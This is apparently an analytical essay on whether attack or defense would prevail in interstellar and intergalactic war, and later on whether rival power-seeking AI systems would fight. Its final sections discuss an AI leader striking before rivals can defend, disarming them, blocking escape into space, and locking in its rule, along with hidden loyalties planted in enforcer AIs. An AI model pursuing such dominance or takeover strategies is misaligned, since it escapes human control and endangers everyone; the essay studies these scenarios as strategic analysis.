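The lasers also have to fill the aperture. Suppose N small lasers, each of width d, are scattered over a disk of width D. Their amplitudes add where their waves arrive in step, so the light there is N² times as intense as one laser's. But the waves arrive in step only over a central spot whose area is (d/D)² times that of one laser's spot. That spot therefore receives N²(d/D)² times the power of one laser. The whole array emits N times the power of one laser, so the spot's share is N(d/D)², which is roughly the fraction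 of the disk that the lasers cover. If they cover 1% of the disk, about 99% of the power misses the spot, a loss engineers call the thinned-array curse.

Swarms around different stars should therefore each aim their own beam at the same place, so that the powers add. They should not act as one giant array, because they would fill only a few trillionths of a galaxy's disk. Using separate beams also answers the critique's objection that no signal could keep a galaxy-wide array synchronized during a battle, because the beams need only a timetable, which the attacker can send out 100,000 years ahead.

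*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (sgeos, 2026) rules out intergalactic lasers on the grounds that even a planet-sized aperture would make a spot about 20 AU wide. The correct figure is about 0.02 AU, so the argument depends on a thousandfold error.

But a narrow beam is very hard to aim. The laser arrives five million years after the target gave off the light the attacker sees. Over that time, an unforeseen acceleration of 2 × 10^-23 meters per second squared would shift the target by 300 km. The Sun would accelerate that much if it shone more strongly to one side by one part in 27 billion. Millidge is probably too confident that the attacker could hit a planet with such a small spot.

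But the attacker can widen the beam. A 10^35-watt beam spread over a circle 30 million km in radius still delivers about 3.5 × 10^13 watts per square meter. At that intensity, the Earth would absorb enough energy in about half a day to blow it apart. Lasers are therefore deadly to anything on a predictable orbit, and they give no warning, because the first light the victim sees is the attack itself.

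### Targets that keep moving

Millidge proposes that the defender leave predictable orbits and spread across billions of habitats that change course at random. He says that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog." The habitats would run on fusion, using hydrogen pulled out of the defender's stars, a process he calls starlifting. Anything that stays near a star or the galaxy's central black hole would be expendable.

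Suppose a habitat changes its speed by one meter per second in a direction that the attacker can't predict. Five million years later, it could be anywhere within about 1,000 AU of where the attacker expects it. Suppose also that destroying it takes 10^11 joules per square meter, enough to vaporize ten tonnes of material behind each square meter of surface. To be sure of destroying the habitat, the attacker has to deliver that much energy per square meter across the whole area where it could be, which comes to about 8 × 10^39 joules. Making the beam wider or narrower doesn't change the total.

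If the habitat weighs a million tonnes and its engine's exhaust leaves at 10 km per second, the push takes about 5 × 10^12 joules. The attacker needs more than 10^27 times as much energy. Apart from encryption, this is the largest advantage a defender has in any conflict considered so far. A push of 10 meters per second would multiply the attacker's energy by 100 and the defender's by ten.

The attacker could also burn a galaxy's whole disk instead of guessing where the targets are. For a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, doing this at the same intensity would take about 7 × 10^52 joules, which is a galaxy's entire output for some 220 million years. In that time, many habitats would drift back into places the beams had already swept. The energy needed is still less than a thousandth of what a galaxy's hydrogen would release in fusion. Distance therefore makes extermination by laser very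 slow and unreliable, but the attacker could still have enough energy to attempt it.

The critique is right that scattered habitats give off as much total waste heat as concentrated ones, and a galaxy full of industry will glow in the infrared however its owner arranges it. But the attacker needs to know where each habitat will be when the beam arrives, and an old infrared image doesn't show that.

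The critique is stronger on black holes. Millidge suggests hiding important machinery in a black hole's "shadow", where the black hole would absorb or deflect a beam from a known direction. But gravity also bends light around a black hole and can focus it on the far side. If the target were 10 AU behind the black hole at the center of our galaxy, an attacker could aim about 1.3 AU to one side of the black hole, and gravity would bend the beam onto the target.

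Dispersal also slows communication. A signal crosses a computer 1,000 km wide in about 3 milliseconds, but a message and its reply take two years between habitats a light-year apart. Millidge expects the most powerful minds to need dense hardware, so a scattered civilization would think more slowly or less deeply than a compact one. Waiting for danger before dispersing won't work, because lasers arrive without warning. He recommends spreading out in advance and keeping cold, inactive spare factories on obscure orbits, along with copies of minds and enough weapons to strike back.

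### Projectiles that steer

To hit a moving habitat, the attacker needs a weapon that can find its target in flight. A relativistic projectile can carry sensors and small engines to do this. The attacker aims it at a general region, and the projectile selects a target during the last tens of thousands of years of flight. At 90% of the speed of light (0.9c), each kilogram has 1.2 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy, the energy of a 28-megaton bomb, so the projectile needs no warhead.

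Without steering, such projectiles are nearly useless against a galaxy. If an attacker broke a million-kilogram payload into one-gram pieces and scattered them over a disk 100,000 light-years wide, the pieces would be about 3 light-years apart, and almost all would hit nothing.

Unlike a laser, a projectile can arrive after the news of its launch. Light from a launch at distance d takes d/c to reach the defender, and the projectile takes d/v, so the longest possible warning is

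d(1/v − 1/c).

From Andromeda at 0.9c, that is about 278,000 years. At 0.99c it falls to about 25,000 years.

The defender gets all of this time only if it sees the launch. Millidge concedes that an attacker could probably hide launches among the light and heat from its industry, and could keep the projectiles cold and dark on the way. Launching a million-tonne projectile at 0.9c takes 1.2 × 10^26 joules, the Sun's output over a third of a second.

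Stealth gets harder near the target because the projectile runs into denser gas, which heats it. Intergalactic space may have only one atom in every ten cubic meters, so collisions would heat an iron ball about 60 meters across by only about 36 watts. In the disk of a galaxy, with about one atom per cubic centimeter, the heating rises to about 360 megawatts, enough to make the projectile glow. Making it long and thin would reduce the heating, since it would hit less gas.

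Defenders can spread dust along an attacker's likely approaches, as Millidge suggests. At 0.9c, a one-milligram grain hits with the energy of about 28 tons of TNT. The impact wouldn't stop a million-tonne slug, but it would make a visible flash.

### Nudging a projectile aside

The defender only has to make the projectile miss, not absorb its energy. Space is so empty that a projectile that misses will almost certainly never hit anything else.

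Suppose the million-tonne slug is heading for a habitat with a radius of 100 km, and light first reveals it one light-hour away. That light reaches the habitat an hour later, when the slug is only six light-minutes away and 400 seconds from impact. If the defender fires a laser immediately, the beam meets the slug about 210 seconds before impact. To make the slug miss, the laser must give it a sideways speed of about 475 meters per second.

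The laser can supply this by boiling material off one side of the slug, so that the escaping vapor pushes the slug the other way. If the vapor leaves at 3 km per second, about a third of the slug must boil off, which takes roughly 5 × 10^15 joules. The launch took 20 billion times as much. Even if only a thousandth of the laser's energy does useful work, the launch still took 20 million times as much energy as the laser uses.

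Early warning makes deflection much easier, as it does with an asteroid. If the slug becomes detectable one light-year out, the beam reaches it three weeks before impact, and a push of about 5 centimeters per second is enough.

The critique gives the defender 4,000 seconds in the first case because it counts the slug's travel time without subtracting the hour that light from the launch takes to reach the defender. It also gives about 10^20 joules as the energy needed to push the slug aside at 25 meters per second, but about 3 × 10^14 joules would be enough at the vapor speed used above. Even the higher figure is less than a millionth of the launch energy.

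People have already designed smaller versions of this defense against asteroids. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) calculates that a laser array 4.5 meters wide, with 35 kilowatts of light, could boil an asteroid's surface from about 125 km away. A one-meter array would have to come within 28 km. The range grows in proportion to the width of the array, so a civilization able to build enormous arrays can also hit a projectile while it is still far away.

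A projectile that can steer is harder to stop than a slug. It can correct for a small push, so the defender also has to wreck its sensors or engines. It can dodge as well. In the hour or so between light leaving the projectile and the laser reaching it, it could move up to 72,000 km by accelerating sideways at 10 meters per second squared. For a laser station one light-minute away, the delay is only about two minutes, and the projectile can move 72 km.

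The defender therefore needs armed outposts close to wherever projectiles might pass. It would need roughly 3 × 10^21 of them to cover a sphere 100,000 light-years across so that every path through it comes within about a light-minute of an outpost. At a thousand tonnes each, they would weigh about one and a half times as much as Jupiter, a tiny fraction of the mass available to a civilization that owns a galaxy.

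### Saturating the defense

Each outpost can shoot at only a limited number of projectiles. With the energy needed to launch the million-tonne slug, an attacker could send a million one-tonne projectiles through the same gap at the same moment. An outpost that needs a second per shot would stop only a small fraction of them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, the defender eventually holds because crowding limits how much force the attacker can concentrate at one point. Interstellar space has almost no such limit, so an attacker can break through the outer defenses wherever it chooses.

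Millidge expects the attacker to try roughly this. Its lasers would hit every fixed target at once, while projectiles arrived from many directions to overwhelm the defensive lasers. Each projectile would split near the end of its flight into smaller ones that dodge at random. Projectiles traveling at 0.9c would have to leave 278,000 years before the lasers fire to arrive at the same time, which risks giving away the surprise. After firing its lasers, the attacker would have to wait 5 million years to see what they hit, and keep shooting blindly in the meantime.

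Whether this is worthwhile depends on what fraction of the projectiles hit. Building a million-tonne habitat takes about 10^17 joules, based on Freitas's estimate of 100 million joules per kilogram. Launching a one-kilogram projectile at 0.9c takes about the same, and a direct hit would destroy the habitat. If every projectile hit, the attacker would use about as much energy as the defender lost, and a lighter projectile might let the attacker use less. If one in a thousand hits, the attacker uses a thousand times as much energy as the defender loses.

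The defender's advantage against projectiles is much less secure than its advantage against lasers, because it depends on detection, deflection and decoys that all have to keep working under bombardment. Millidge accepts that a defender could lose a great deal over time, and he recommends enough spare sensors and lasers to keep the network running after a heavy first strike.

### Ships that have to stop

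A projectile can only destroy its target, so an attacker that wants to take over a galaxy has to send machines that slow down on arrival. It can accelerate them with its own lasers on the way out, but it has no lasers at the destination to slow them down.

Ships that brake with rockets have to carry the fuel. With an exhaust speed of 0.1c, which is very good for a fusion engine, a ship arriving at 0.1c needs about 1.7 kg of fuel for each kilogram that comes to rest. At 0.5c it needs about 240 kg, and at 0.9c about 2.5 million kg. Wiblin says the braking equipment roughly doubles the load, which is close only for slow ships.

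The critique points out that a ship could brake without fuel. A light sail can slow it using light from the stars ahead. A magnetic sail, which is a large magnetic field around the ship, drags against the thin ionized gas in space. To lose half its speed, a ship has to sweep up about its own mass in gas. At the gas density in our part of the galaxy, a million-tonne ship with a field about 4,500 km in radius could do that over one light-year. The rocket equation is therefore less of an obstacle than Millidge claims.

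Braking still makes the ship detectable. A million-tonne ship that slows from 0.1c to rest over a thousand years releases an average of about 14 trillion watts. If that energy came out as visible light, a telescope 1,000 km wide would collect about 25,000 photons from it every second at a distance of 1,000 light-years. A light sail adds little heat, but it is also hard to hide because it has to be large and reflective to work.

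When the ships arrive, the defender has had millions of years to prepare its factories and lasers, and the attacker's reinforcements are at least 2.5 million years away. Millidge expects an attacker to send small ships, and only after long bombardment has broken the defenses.

### One probe that gets through

An attacker might not need to break the target's defenses if it can send small ships that copy themselves. sgeos rates self-replicating probes as the strongest intergalactic weapon because they use the target galaxy's material and energy. A probe traveling at 0.1c would take 25 million years to reach Andromeda, and its descendants might need another 2 to 10 million years to spread through the galaxy. In this account, the defender has to stop every probe, because any one that gets through can restart the swarm.

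That would be true of an empty galaxy. In one the defender already occupies, the probe has to find material that nobody is using or watching, then multiply unnoticed. Suppose the attacker sends a trillion probes, one in a million slips past the outer sensors, and one in a million of those founds a hidden colony. On average, one succeeds. The odds of getting past each of the defender's two screens multiply, so neither screen has to be perfect, but together they have to be extremely good.

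A colony also needs time to grow. An early design by Freitas, which sgeos cites, would take 500 years to copy itself. At that rate, one machine would take about 20,000 years to become a trillion. Much faster designs may be possible at the technology ceiling, but faster growth gives off more heat, as it does on a planet.

At the error rate sgeos assumes for ordinary, unprotected chips, cosmic rays would flip each bit of a probe's memory about eight times during a 25-million-year trip. The probe can correct these errors by keeping five copies of its memory, comparing them once a day and restoring each bit by majority vote. If the flips are independent and the comparing circuits keep working, the chance of losing even one bit out of a trillion during the trip is about one in 17,000. Keeping those circuits and the rest of the hardware working for that long is harder, and nobody has tested any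 material for anything like 25 million years.

Copying errors could also change what probes do. A probe that stops attacking and only reproduces will tend to outbreed the others. That would spoil the attacker's plan, but the defender would still lose the galaxy's resources to machines that nobody controls.

Smuggled probes are probably the best way to attack a dispersed civilization. Once established, they could build lasers and fire at targets a few hundred light-years away instead of 2.5 million. Millidge agrees that this would be the attacker's long-term aim, but he thinks the defender could prevent it by tracking every sizable use of matter and energy in its galaxy. That is plausible in peacetime, but the sensors needed for this tracking would be among the first targets in a war.

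### Stronger rivals and unknown physics

The two galaxies in this war are assumed to be about equal. This doesn't make the result circular, despite the critique's objection, because a cost ratio is meant to compare the two sides at equal spending. But two civilizations would be equal only by coincidence, since one might have started a billion years earlier and taken over a thousand galaxies before the other had filled one.

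The crudest attack, burning a galaxy's whole disk, would take about 220 million years with the output of one galaxy, but only 220,000 with the output of a thousand. Habitats drifting at 1 km per second would move less than a light-year in that time, so few would escape into places the beams had already swept. The defender could armor its habitats with 100 tonnes per square meter instead of ten, or move them out of the disk into the much larger halo. Each of these would multiply the energy the attacker needs, but an attacker with a large enough advantage in resources could still destroy the dispersed habitats.

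The analysis also assumes that physics contains no large surprises. If anything could travel faster than light, an attack could arrive with fresh targeting information and no warning, and most of the defender's advantage would disappear. If wormholes were possible, a single probe could carry one end of a wormhole into the enemy galaxy and bring an army through it. The defender could also use wormholes to gather its forces at any point within moments. Millidge excludes these cases, which is reasonable because we can't tell from known physics which side they would favor.

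### Closer rivals

Millidge thinks attack and defense are much more evenly matched between neighboring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy, with only a small advantage for the defender. The table shows how quickly the defender's protection shrinks as distances get shorter. The last two columns use the earlier example of a habitat that changes its speed by one meter per second.

| Distance | Longest warning at 0.9c | Longest warning at 0.99c | How far the habitat can drift during light's round trip | How long the Sun takes to emit the energy to burn every place it could be |
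|---|---|---|---|---|
| One light-hour | 400 seconds | 36 seconds | 7 km | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 170 days | 15 days | 265,000 km | About a minute |
| 50,000 light-years (half the width of the galaxy) | 5,600 years | 500 years | 21 AU | 260 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | About 1,000 AU | 650,000 years |

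At shorter distances, warning time falls in proportion to the distance, but the energy needed to hit a moving target falls with the square of the distance. A habitat at the nearest star would have to change its speed by about 600 km per second to be as safe from a laser as a habitat in Andromeda that changes its speed by one meter per second.

Dispersal can still work between neighbors if there are enough habitats. If each habitat changed its speed by 1 meter per second, an attacker using one star's full output could kill one per minute and would need almost 2,000 years to kill a billion. If each changed its speed by 100 meters per second, the attacker would need about a week per habitat, or roughly 20 million years for all of them. But the attacker would see its results 8.4 years after firing and could correct its aim. The spot would also be much smaller. A 1,000 km aperture, far too small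 for a war with Andromeda, makes a spot about 50 km in radius at 4.2 light-years.

Any civilization that pushes spacecraft with lasers will have laser weapons, whether or not it wants them, and even very small arrays can be dangerous. *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers* (Hibberd, 2024) studies a proposed series of laser arrays for deflecting asteroids and launching probes. According to Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024), Hibberd sets a limit of 100 watts per square meter at the Earth, less than a tenth of the strength of sunlight. To meet that limit, even an array ten meters on a side would have to stay beyond the Moon.

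The advice about moving does not apply to a civilization that lives on planets. A neighboring civilization that aimed a Sun-like star's entire output at the Earth could deliver enough energy in about ten seconds to boil away the oceans, and enough in six days to blow the planet apart. The Earth is 12,700 km wide, and its position 8.4 years from now is easy to calculate.

Projectiles are also more dangerous to planets than to habitats. A defender must give a slug 64 times as much sideways speed to make it miss the Earth as to make it miss a habitat 100 km in radius. If the defender first sees the slug one light-hour out, missing the Earth takes about 30 km per second, more than gently boiling the slug's surface can supply. The million-tonne slug would hit with hundreds of times the energy of the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

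Gwern Branwen's *Colder Wars* lists four conditions that made a first strike so tempting early in the Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each would be devastating, nothing could stop them, and the victim would have too little warning to retaliate. A laser at a neighboring star meets all four conditions against a rival that keeps everything on planets, but few of them against one that has spread out, because the survivors could build their own lasers and the attacker's planets would be just as easy to find.

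A civilization remains exposed in this way from its first settlements in space until it can live without planets and stars. Millidge thinks humanity should move a sensible share of its population into free-flying habitats early. Wiblin sees less urgency, since nobody has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years, and he expects backups on random orbits around the solar system to be feasible within a thousand years. Those orbits would help much more against an attacker in a distant galaxy than against a rival elsewhere in the solar system, who could see where each habitat was a few hours ago.

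## Would rival AI systems fight, and could one win before technology levels off?

Two AI systems that develop in the same solar system can attack each other long before either has every useful technology. If the more advanced system destroys or disarms the other before losing its lead, it won't matter whether a fully developed defense could have held.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine when the first powerful AI system would end up as the only one. They assume that such systems seek power and that the leading system has a reason to attack before an equal emerges.

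### A race between attack and defense

Let AT be the time the leader needs for its attack, DT the time its rival needs for a defense, and LT the rival's lag. The leader wins if

AT < LT + DT.

The model assumes that both systems take the same time to become powerful, so this time does not affect the comparison.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical cases without units, but we can read the numbers as days. In one, the lag averages 60 days, the attack takes 6 and the defense takes 3. The attack comes 57 days before the defense is ready, so the leader almost certainly wins even if each time varies by a few days. In the other, the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 and the defense takes 3. The defense is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

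Defense takes less time than attack in both cases, but that can't save a system that starts two months late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think the leader is likely to have the advantage, because either the lag or the defense will probably take longer than the attack. Their evidence about defense comes from cybersecurity at low levels of spending, where attackers do best. Lags should be shorter if many developers are at similar levels, and longer if progress comes in large jumps.

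At the technology ceiling, the lag in knowledge is zero, and the condition becomes AT < DT, meaning that attacks take less time to build than defenses. In the 60-day case, this lowers the leader's chance of winning from nearly 100% to about 2%. But if defenses do take longer to build than attacks, whichever system starts building weapons first can win, even against rivals with equal knowledge.

In the model, a system that has finished its defenses doesn't have to race, because a finished defense stops every later attack. This assumption is reasonable for software with no flaws left, but much less so for a city within range of missiles.

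Nick Bostrom has argued that the rate at which progress accelerates also matters. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a sharp speedup in improvement, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead then finishes three months before its follower reaches the speedup. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model leaves acceleration out, because success in it depends only on who is ready first, not on the two sides' relative strength. They accept that acceleration would matter if greater strength raised the chance of winning. It surely does in a physical war, so their model probably understates the advantage of a head start.

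### What a head start can settle

A lead in knowledge ends when technology levels off, but the leader can use it before then to gain a lead in resources. Suppose two systems build self-copying industry in space that doubles in size every year, and one starts five years before the other. The leader stays 32 times as large, and if both grow until there is nothing left to claim, it gets about 97% of the resources. If the industry doubles every month, a head start of one year gives the leader 99.98%.

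The leader's advantage can also increase over time if larger economies grow faster, for example because they do more research. Suppose each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, and the leader is a year ahead. Under this formula, the leader would reach infinite size at a finite date. Ten years before that date, it is only 10% larger than its rival, but a month before, it is 13 times as large. Real growth would reach physical limits first, and the rival could narrow the gap by copying the leader's designs.

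The leader could also try to keep everyone else on Earth. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay about how long institutions could last, points out that a dominant power might need to prevent unauthorized space travel, because anyone who got away could build a civilization strong enough to threaten it. Rocket launches are easy to see, but the leader would have to stop every unauthorized one, since a single self-copying machine that got away could found a rival. The leader would have less to fear if it had already taken all the resources within reach.

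Head starts matter at other stars too, but the first ship to leave may not be the first to arrive. A ship traveling at half the speed of light takes 200 years to cover 100 light-years. A rival that launches 80 years later at 90% of the speed of light arrives about nine years before it. Once technology levels off, both sides can travel at the same top speed, so neither can overtake the other. If distance then favors the defender as strongly as Millidge thinks, a small early lead could permanently decide who owns a region.

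### When neither side trusts the other

Perhaps no rival wins before technology levels off, and several reach that point with similar resources. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, begins with a game in which two identical states each decide whether to attack. The result depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and how good peace is compared with victory. The table illustrates the paper's four cases with invented numbers. Victory is worth 100, defeat is worth 0, and if both states attack, each wins half the time.

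| Chance that an attack succeeds | Value of peace | Gain from attacking a peaceful rival | Best reply to an attack | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 10 | Attack | Offensive War |
| 75% | 80 | −5 | Attack | Security Dilemma |
| 25% | 20 | 5 | Defend | Rope-a-Dope |
| 25% | 80 | −55 | Defend | Stable Deterrence |

In the Security Dilemma, both sides prefer peace, but each would rather attack than wait to be attacked. A side that expects an attack gets 50 by attacking as well and only 25 by defending, so it should attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will. It takes more suspicion to start a war when striking first helps less. If attacks succeeded only 60% of the time, a side should attack only if it put that chance above two in three.

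In the Rope-a-Dope case, each side would rather fight than keep the peace, but would rather defend than attack. The name comes from Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting George Foreman wear himself out with punches.

An AI system could try to reassure a rival by opening all its sites to inspection, but an inspection that proves it isn't preparing an attack also shows the rival where to aim. Strong defenses reduce this problem, because a system that can survive a first strike takes less risk by revealing more, or by waiting when it is unsure.

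### When retaliation deters an attack

A defender that can't stop an attack may still be able to deter it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a system compares the value of peace with the expected value of attacking. If victory is worth 100, peace 50 and a failed attack 40, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of success exceeds about 17%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, the chance has to exceed 75%.

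Second-strike capability goes further, because it also punishes attacks that succeed. If retaliation leaves the winner with only 40, attacking is worse than peace even when victory is certain. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic Victory condition. In the version of their model where states choose how much to spend on arms, the condition holds if the cost of war exceeds half the value of the disputed issues plus the discounted value of ruling the rival's territory.

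The defender doesn't need many survivors for this. The ten or so buried sites that survive in the earlier example are enough if each can ruin something the attacker values more than victory.

Deterrence fails if the attacker can find every site the victim could retaliate from, or if the victim can't tell who attacked. It can also fail if the attacker has copies of itself around many stars. Dispersal protects such a system from extermination and makes it harder to threaten, because it might accept the loss of a planet.

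The threat of retaliation also has a credibility problem, because retaliating does nothing for a victim that has already lost everything. The victim could solve this in advance by building a machine that retaliates automatically, but then a false alarm could start a war. If the machine has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each year, it has a 63% chance of at least one within 10,000 years. To keep the risk below 1% over a million years, the yearly chance has to be below one in 100 million.

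### Why rivals might fail to make a deal

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both should usually prefer some agreement to fighting. Suppose two systems dispute resources worth 100, the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger side can expect 50 from war and the weaker side 30, so both do better with any division that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70.

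The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states nevertheless fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss two of his answers and think both would apply to early AI systems.

One is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. If the weaker system in the example is secretly strong enough to win 60% of the time, it can expect 50 from war and will reject an offer of 40. It can say it is stronger than it looks, but a weak system would say the same. Proving its strength might mean revealing forces that are useful only while hidden. The technology ceiling doesn't remove this problem, since each side can still hide the size of its forces.

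The other answer is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the stronger side is growing and will soon have a 90% chance of winning. It will then accept no less than 80, leaving its rival with at most 20. The rival can expect 30 from fighting now, so it may attack, even though both would be better off if the stronger side could make a binding promise to leave the rival 30.

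Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a lagging system has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking after receiving them. They also argue that if capabilities grow at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning stays the same or rises over time. This is true if that chance depends on the difference in strength between the two sides. If it depends on the ratio, a leader with a one-year head start and linear growth is twice as strong as its rival after the rival's first year, but only 10% stronger after ten. The lagging system might then benefit from delaying a fight.

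AI might also make binding promises easier. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems whose goals represent a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Each side would have to make sure the other hadn't planted a hidden loyalty in the enforcer, which could be as hard to find as the backdoor in Ken Thompson's compiler. They would also have to hand over their weapons without giving either side a brief chance to win.

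Once technology stops improving and no unclaimed resources are left, large shifts in power should become rarer, and promises should be easier to keep. Concessions would still be risky, because a rival that is given a planet could use its resources to demand another.

### Why a middling balance can be worst

Bressler and colleagues argue that states do best when defense has a large advantage, worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle, and somewhat better again when offense has a large advantage. The usual view is that everyone is worse off the more the balance favors attackers.

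In their main model, each state first chooses how much of its resources to spend on arms and then whether to attack. An attacker with arms a wins against a defender with arms d with probability

ma / (ma + d),

where m measures the advantage of offense. If m is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance, and if m is one-third, the attacker needs three times the defender's.

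This example uses invented values. Each side has one unit of resources per period and values the next period half as much as the present one. They dispute issues worth 0.2 per period, which they split evenly in peace. The winner of a war gets the rival's territory, worth 0.5 per period, but loses 0.1 per period to the war. Permanent peace without arms would be worth 2.2 to each side. In the rows with war, both sides attack, and one of them, chosen at random, gets the attacker's advantage.

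| Advantage of offense (m) | Outcome | Share of resources spent on arms | Average value to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace | 0.5% | 2.19 |
| 1 | Peace | 8% | 2.04 |
| 1.2 | Peace | 18% | 1.85 |
| 1.3 | War | 42% | 1.43 |
| 9 | War | 15% | 1.70 |
| 99 | War | 2% | 1.83 |

While peace holds, a stronger offense makes both sides worse off because they need more arms to deter each other. Above m = 1.2, they can't afford enough arms to deter an attack, so war breaks out and the value of the outcome drops sharply. If m rises further, both sides spend less on arms, because who gets to attack matters more than who has the larger force. At m = 1, 10% more arms raises an attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%, but at m = 9 it raises that chance only from 90% to 90.8%.

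Wars should also be shorter when offense has the advantage. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which has a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate and leading to another. The expected number of operations is therefore (m + 1)/m, which is 11 when m is 0.1, two when m is 1, and about 1.1 when m is 9. One of their equations seems to invert this fraction, but their explanation gives it correctly. The table omits this effect, and including it would make the last two rows somewhat better.

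One of their historical examples is Napoleon, who invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Distance and poor farmland made Russia much harder to attack, so in 1812 he spent half a year building up an army of 685,000, most of which he lost.

Bressler and colleagues conclude that a large shift toward offense can sometimes leave states better off than an expensive peace, because a quick war ends the need for arms. But their measure of welfare is an average over both sides, including the one the war eliminates. If we care about the people or minds on the losing side, a 50% chance of elimination is hard to call an improvement. They also urge caution, since leaders have often started wars they expected to be quick but that lasted for years, such as Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. They say that peaceful unification would be better than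 conquest, although the commitment problem often prevents it.

The upturn should be weaker for AI systems that expect to last millions of years. Very patient states in the model spend everything they have on a war, because the benefits of victory last so long. A greater offensive advantage then helps only by shortening the war.

If Millidge is right about distance, m is very low for rivals in different galaxies and closer to 1 for rivals within one galaxy. The standoffs that use the most resources would then be between neighbors.

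### One ruler or many?

People draw opposite conclusions from the possibility that offense has the advantage. Some see it as a reason to attack first, or to establish a singleton, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a single AI. Suppose a weapon can destroy everyone, nothing can stop it, and each owner has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it by accident or out of madness. With two owners, there is an even chance of avoiding disaster for about 350,000 years. With 10,000 owners, that falls to 69 years. The threat of retaliation doesn't prevent accidents or deter an owner who doesn't care about surviving, so keeping the number of owners very small seems to be the safest policy.

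On the other hand, a weapon that nobody can stop protects the weak. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack. A small AI system with such a weapon might be able to keep its territory even if its rivals were much stronger. The leader therefore has a reason to disarm its rivals before they get the weapon and a reason to leave them alone afterward. Which reason applies depends on how far the rivals lag behind the leader.

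The more rivals a leading system has, the less likely it is to defeat them all. If the leader has an independent 80% chance of defeating each of ten rivals, it defeats all ten only about 11% of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that the leader would have to divide its forces, and that a system unsure whether it is the leader should usually defend rather than attack.

If defense has the advantage at the limits of technology, a lasting patchwork of independent systems is more likely. Nobody can take what another system firmly holds, so borders stay roughly where they were when the defenses matured. Cruel systems are protected as well as peaceful ones, since outsiders couldn't force a tyrant to stop. *AGI and Lock-in* also counts such a patchwork as a kind of permanent outcome if independent groups spread out in different directions and can never again coordinate. But if one system has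 already conquered the others before technology levels off, strong defenses protect its monopoly instead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that having many AI systems would be safer for humanity than having one. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner will probably be unfriendly, but about a tenth of a large population will be friendly. That assumes the chances are independent, which they might not be if every developer uses the same training methods. The friendly systems would also have to survive. They could probably hold their own territory if defense has the advantage, but if offense does, the others might destroy them and the humans they were protecting.

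### How long could one ruler last?

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution could store its goals as complete AI minds, with error correction and many copies in different places. In hard cases, it could start a fresh copy of an original mind and ask for a decision. It could also test its working systems constantly and reset any that had drifted. Loyal AI systems would do all the essential work, so the institution wouldn't depend on human officials, who might grow old, change their minds or join a coup.

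The essay describes its arguments about storing goals and resisting disruption as solid. It expresses less confidence that AI systems would stay loyal, because nobody can list every way in which their values might change. It states that, leaving aliens aside, a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates concern whether someone could build such a society, not whether anyone will.

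The claim about millions of years applies to a case where most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the power to defend itself against external threats. The essay therefore assumes the kind of security that rival AI systems would be fighting over. It gives no reason to think that one of two equal rivals could win such a position, or that either could hold out against the other for a million years.

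The argument is much stronger when the opponents are weaker. An institution with overwhelming resources could assign a loyal AI to watch every person or untrusted system, though according to the essay, much less surveillance would probably be enough. The main doubt raised in the essay is about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage in a world with centralized power than in one with many independent systems.

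Alien civilizations are the main exception, because they could be as strong as the institution or stronger. The institution keeps its territory if nobody can threaten it, but if invasion or destruction is feasible, the outcome is hard to predict, according to the essay. In the models it cites, the first sighting of another civilization is billions of years away, even under assumptions favorable to aliens. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave each galaxy within reach of only a few dozen others. An institution that controls its whole cluster by then will never meet an outside rival again.
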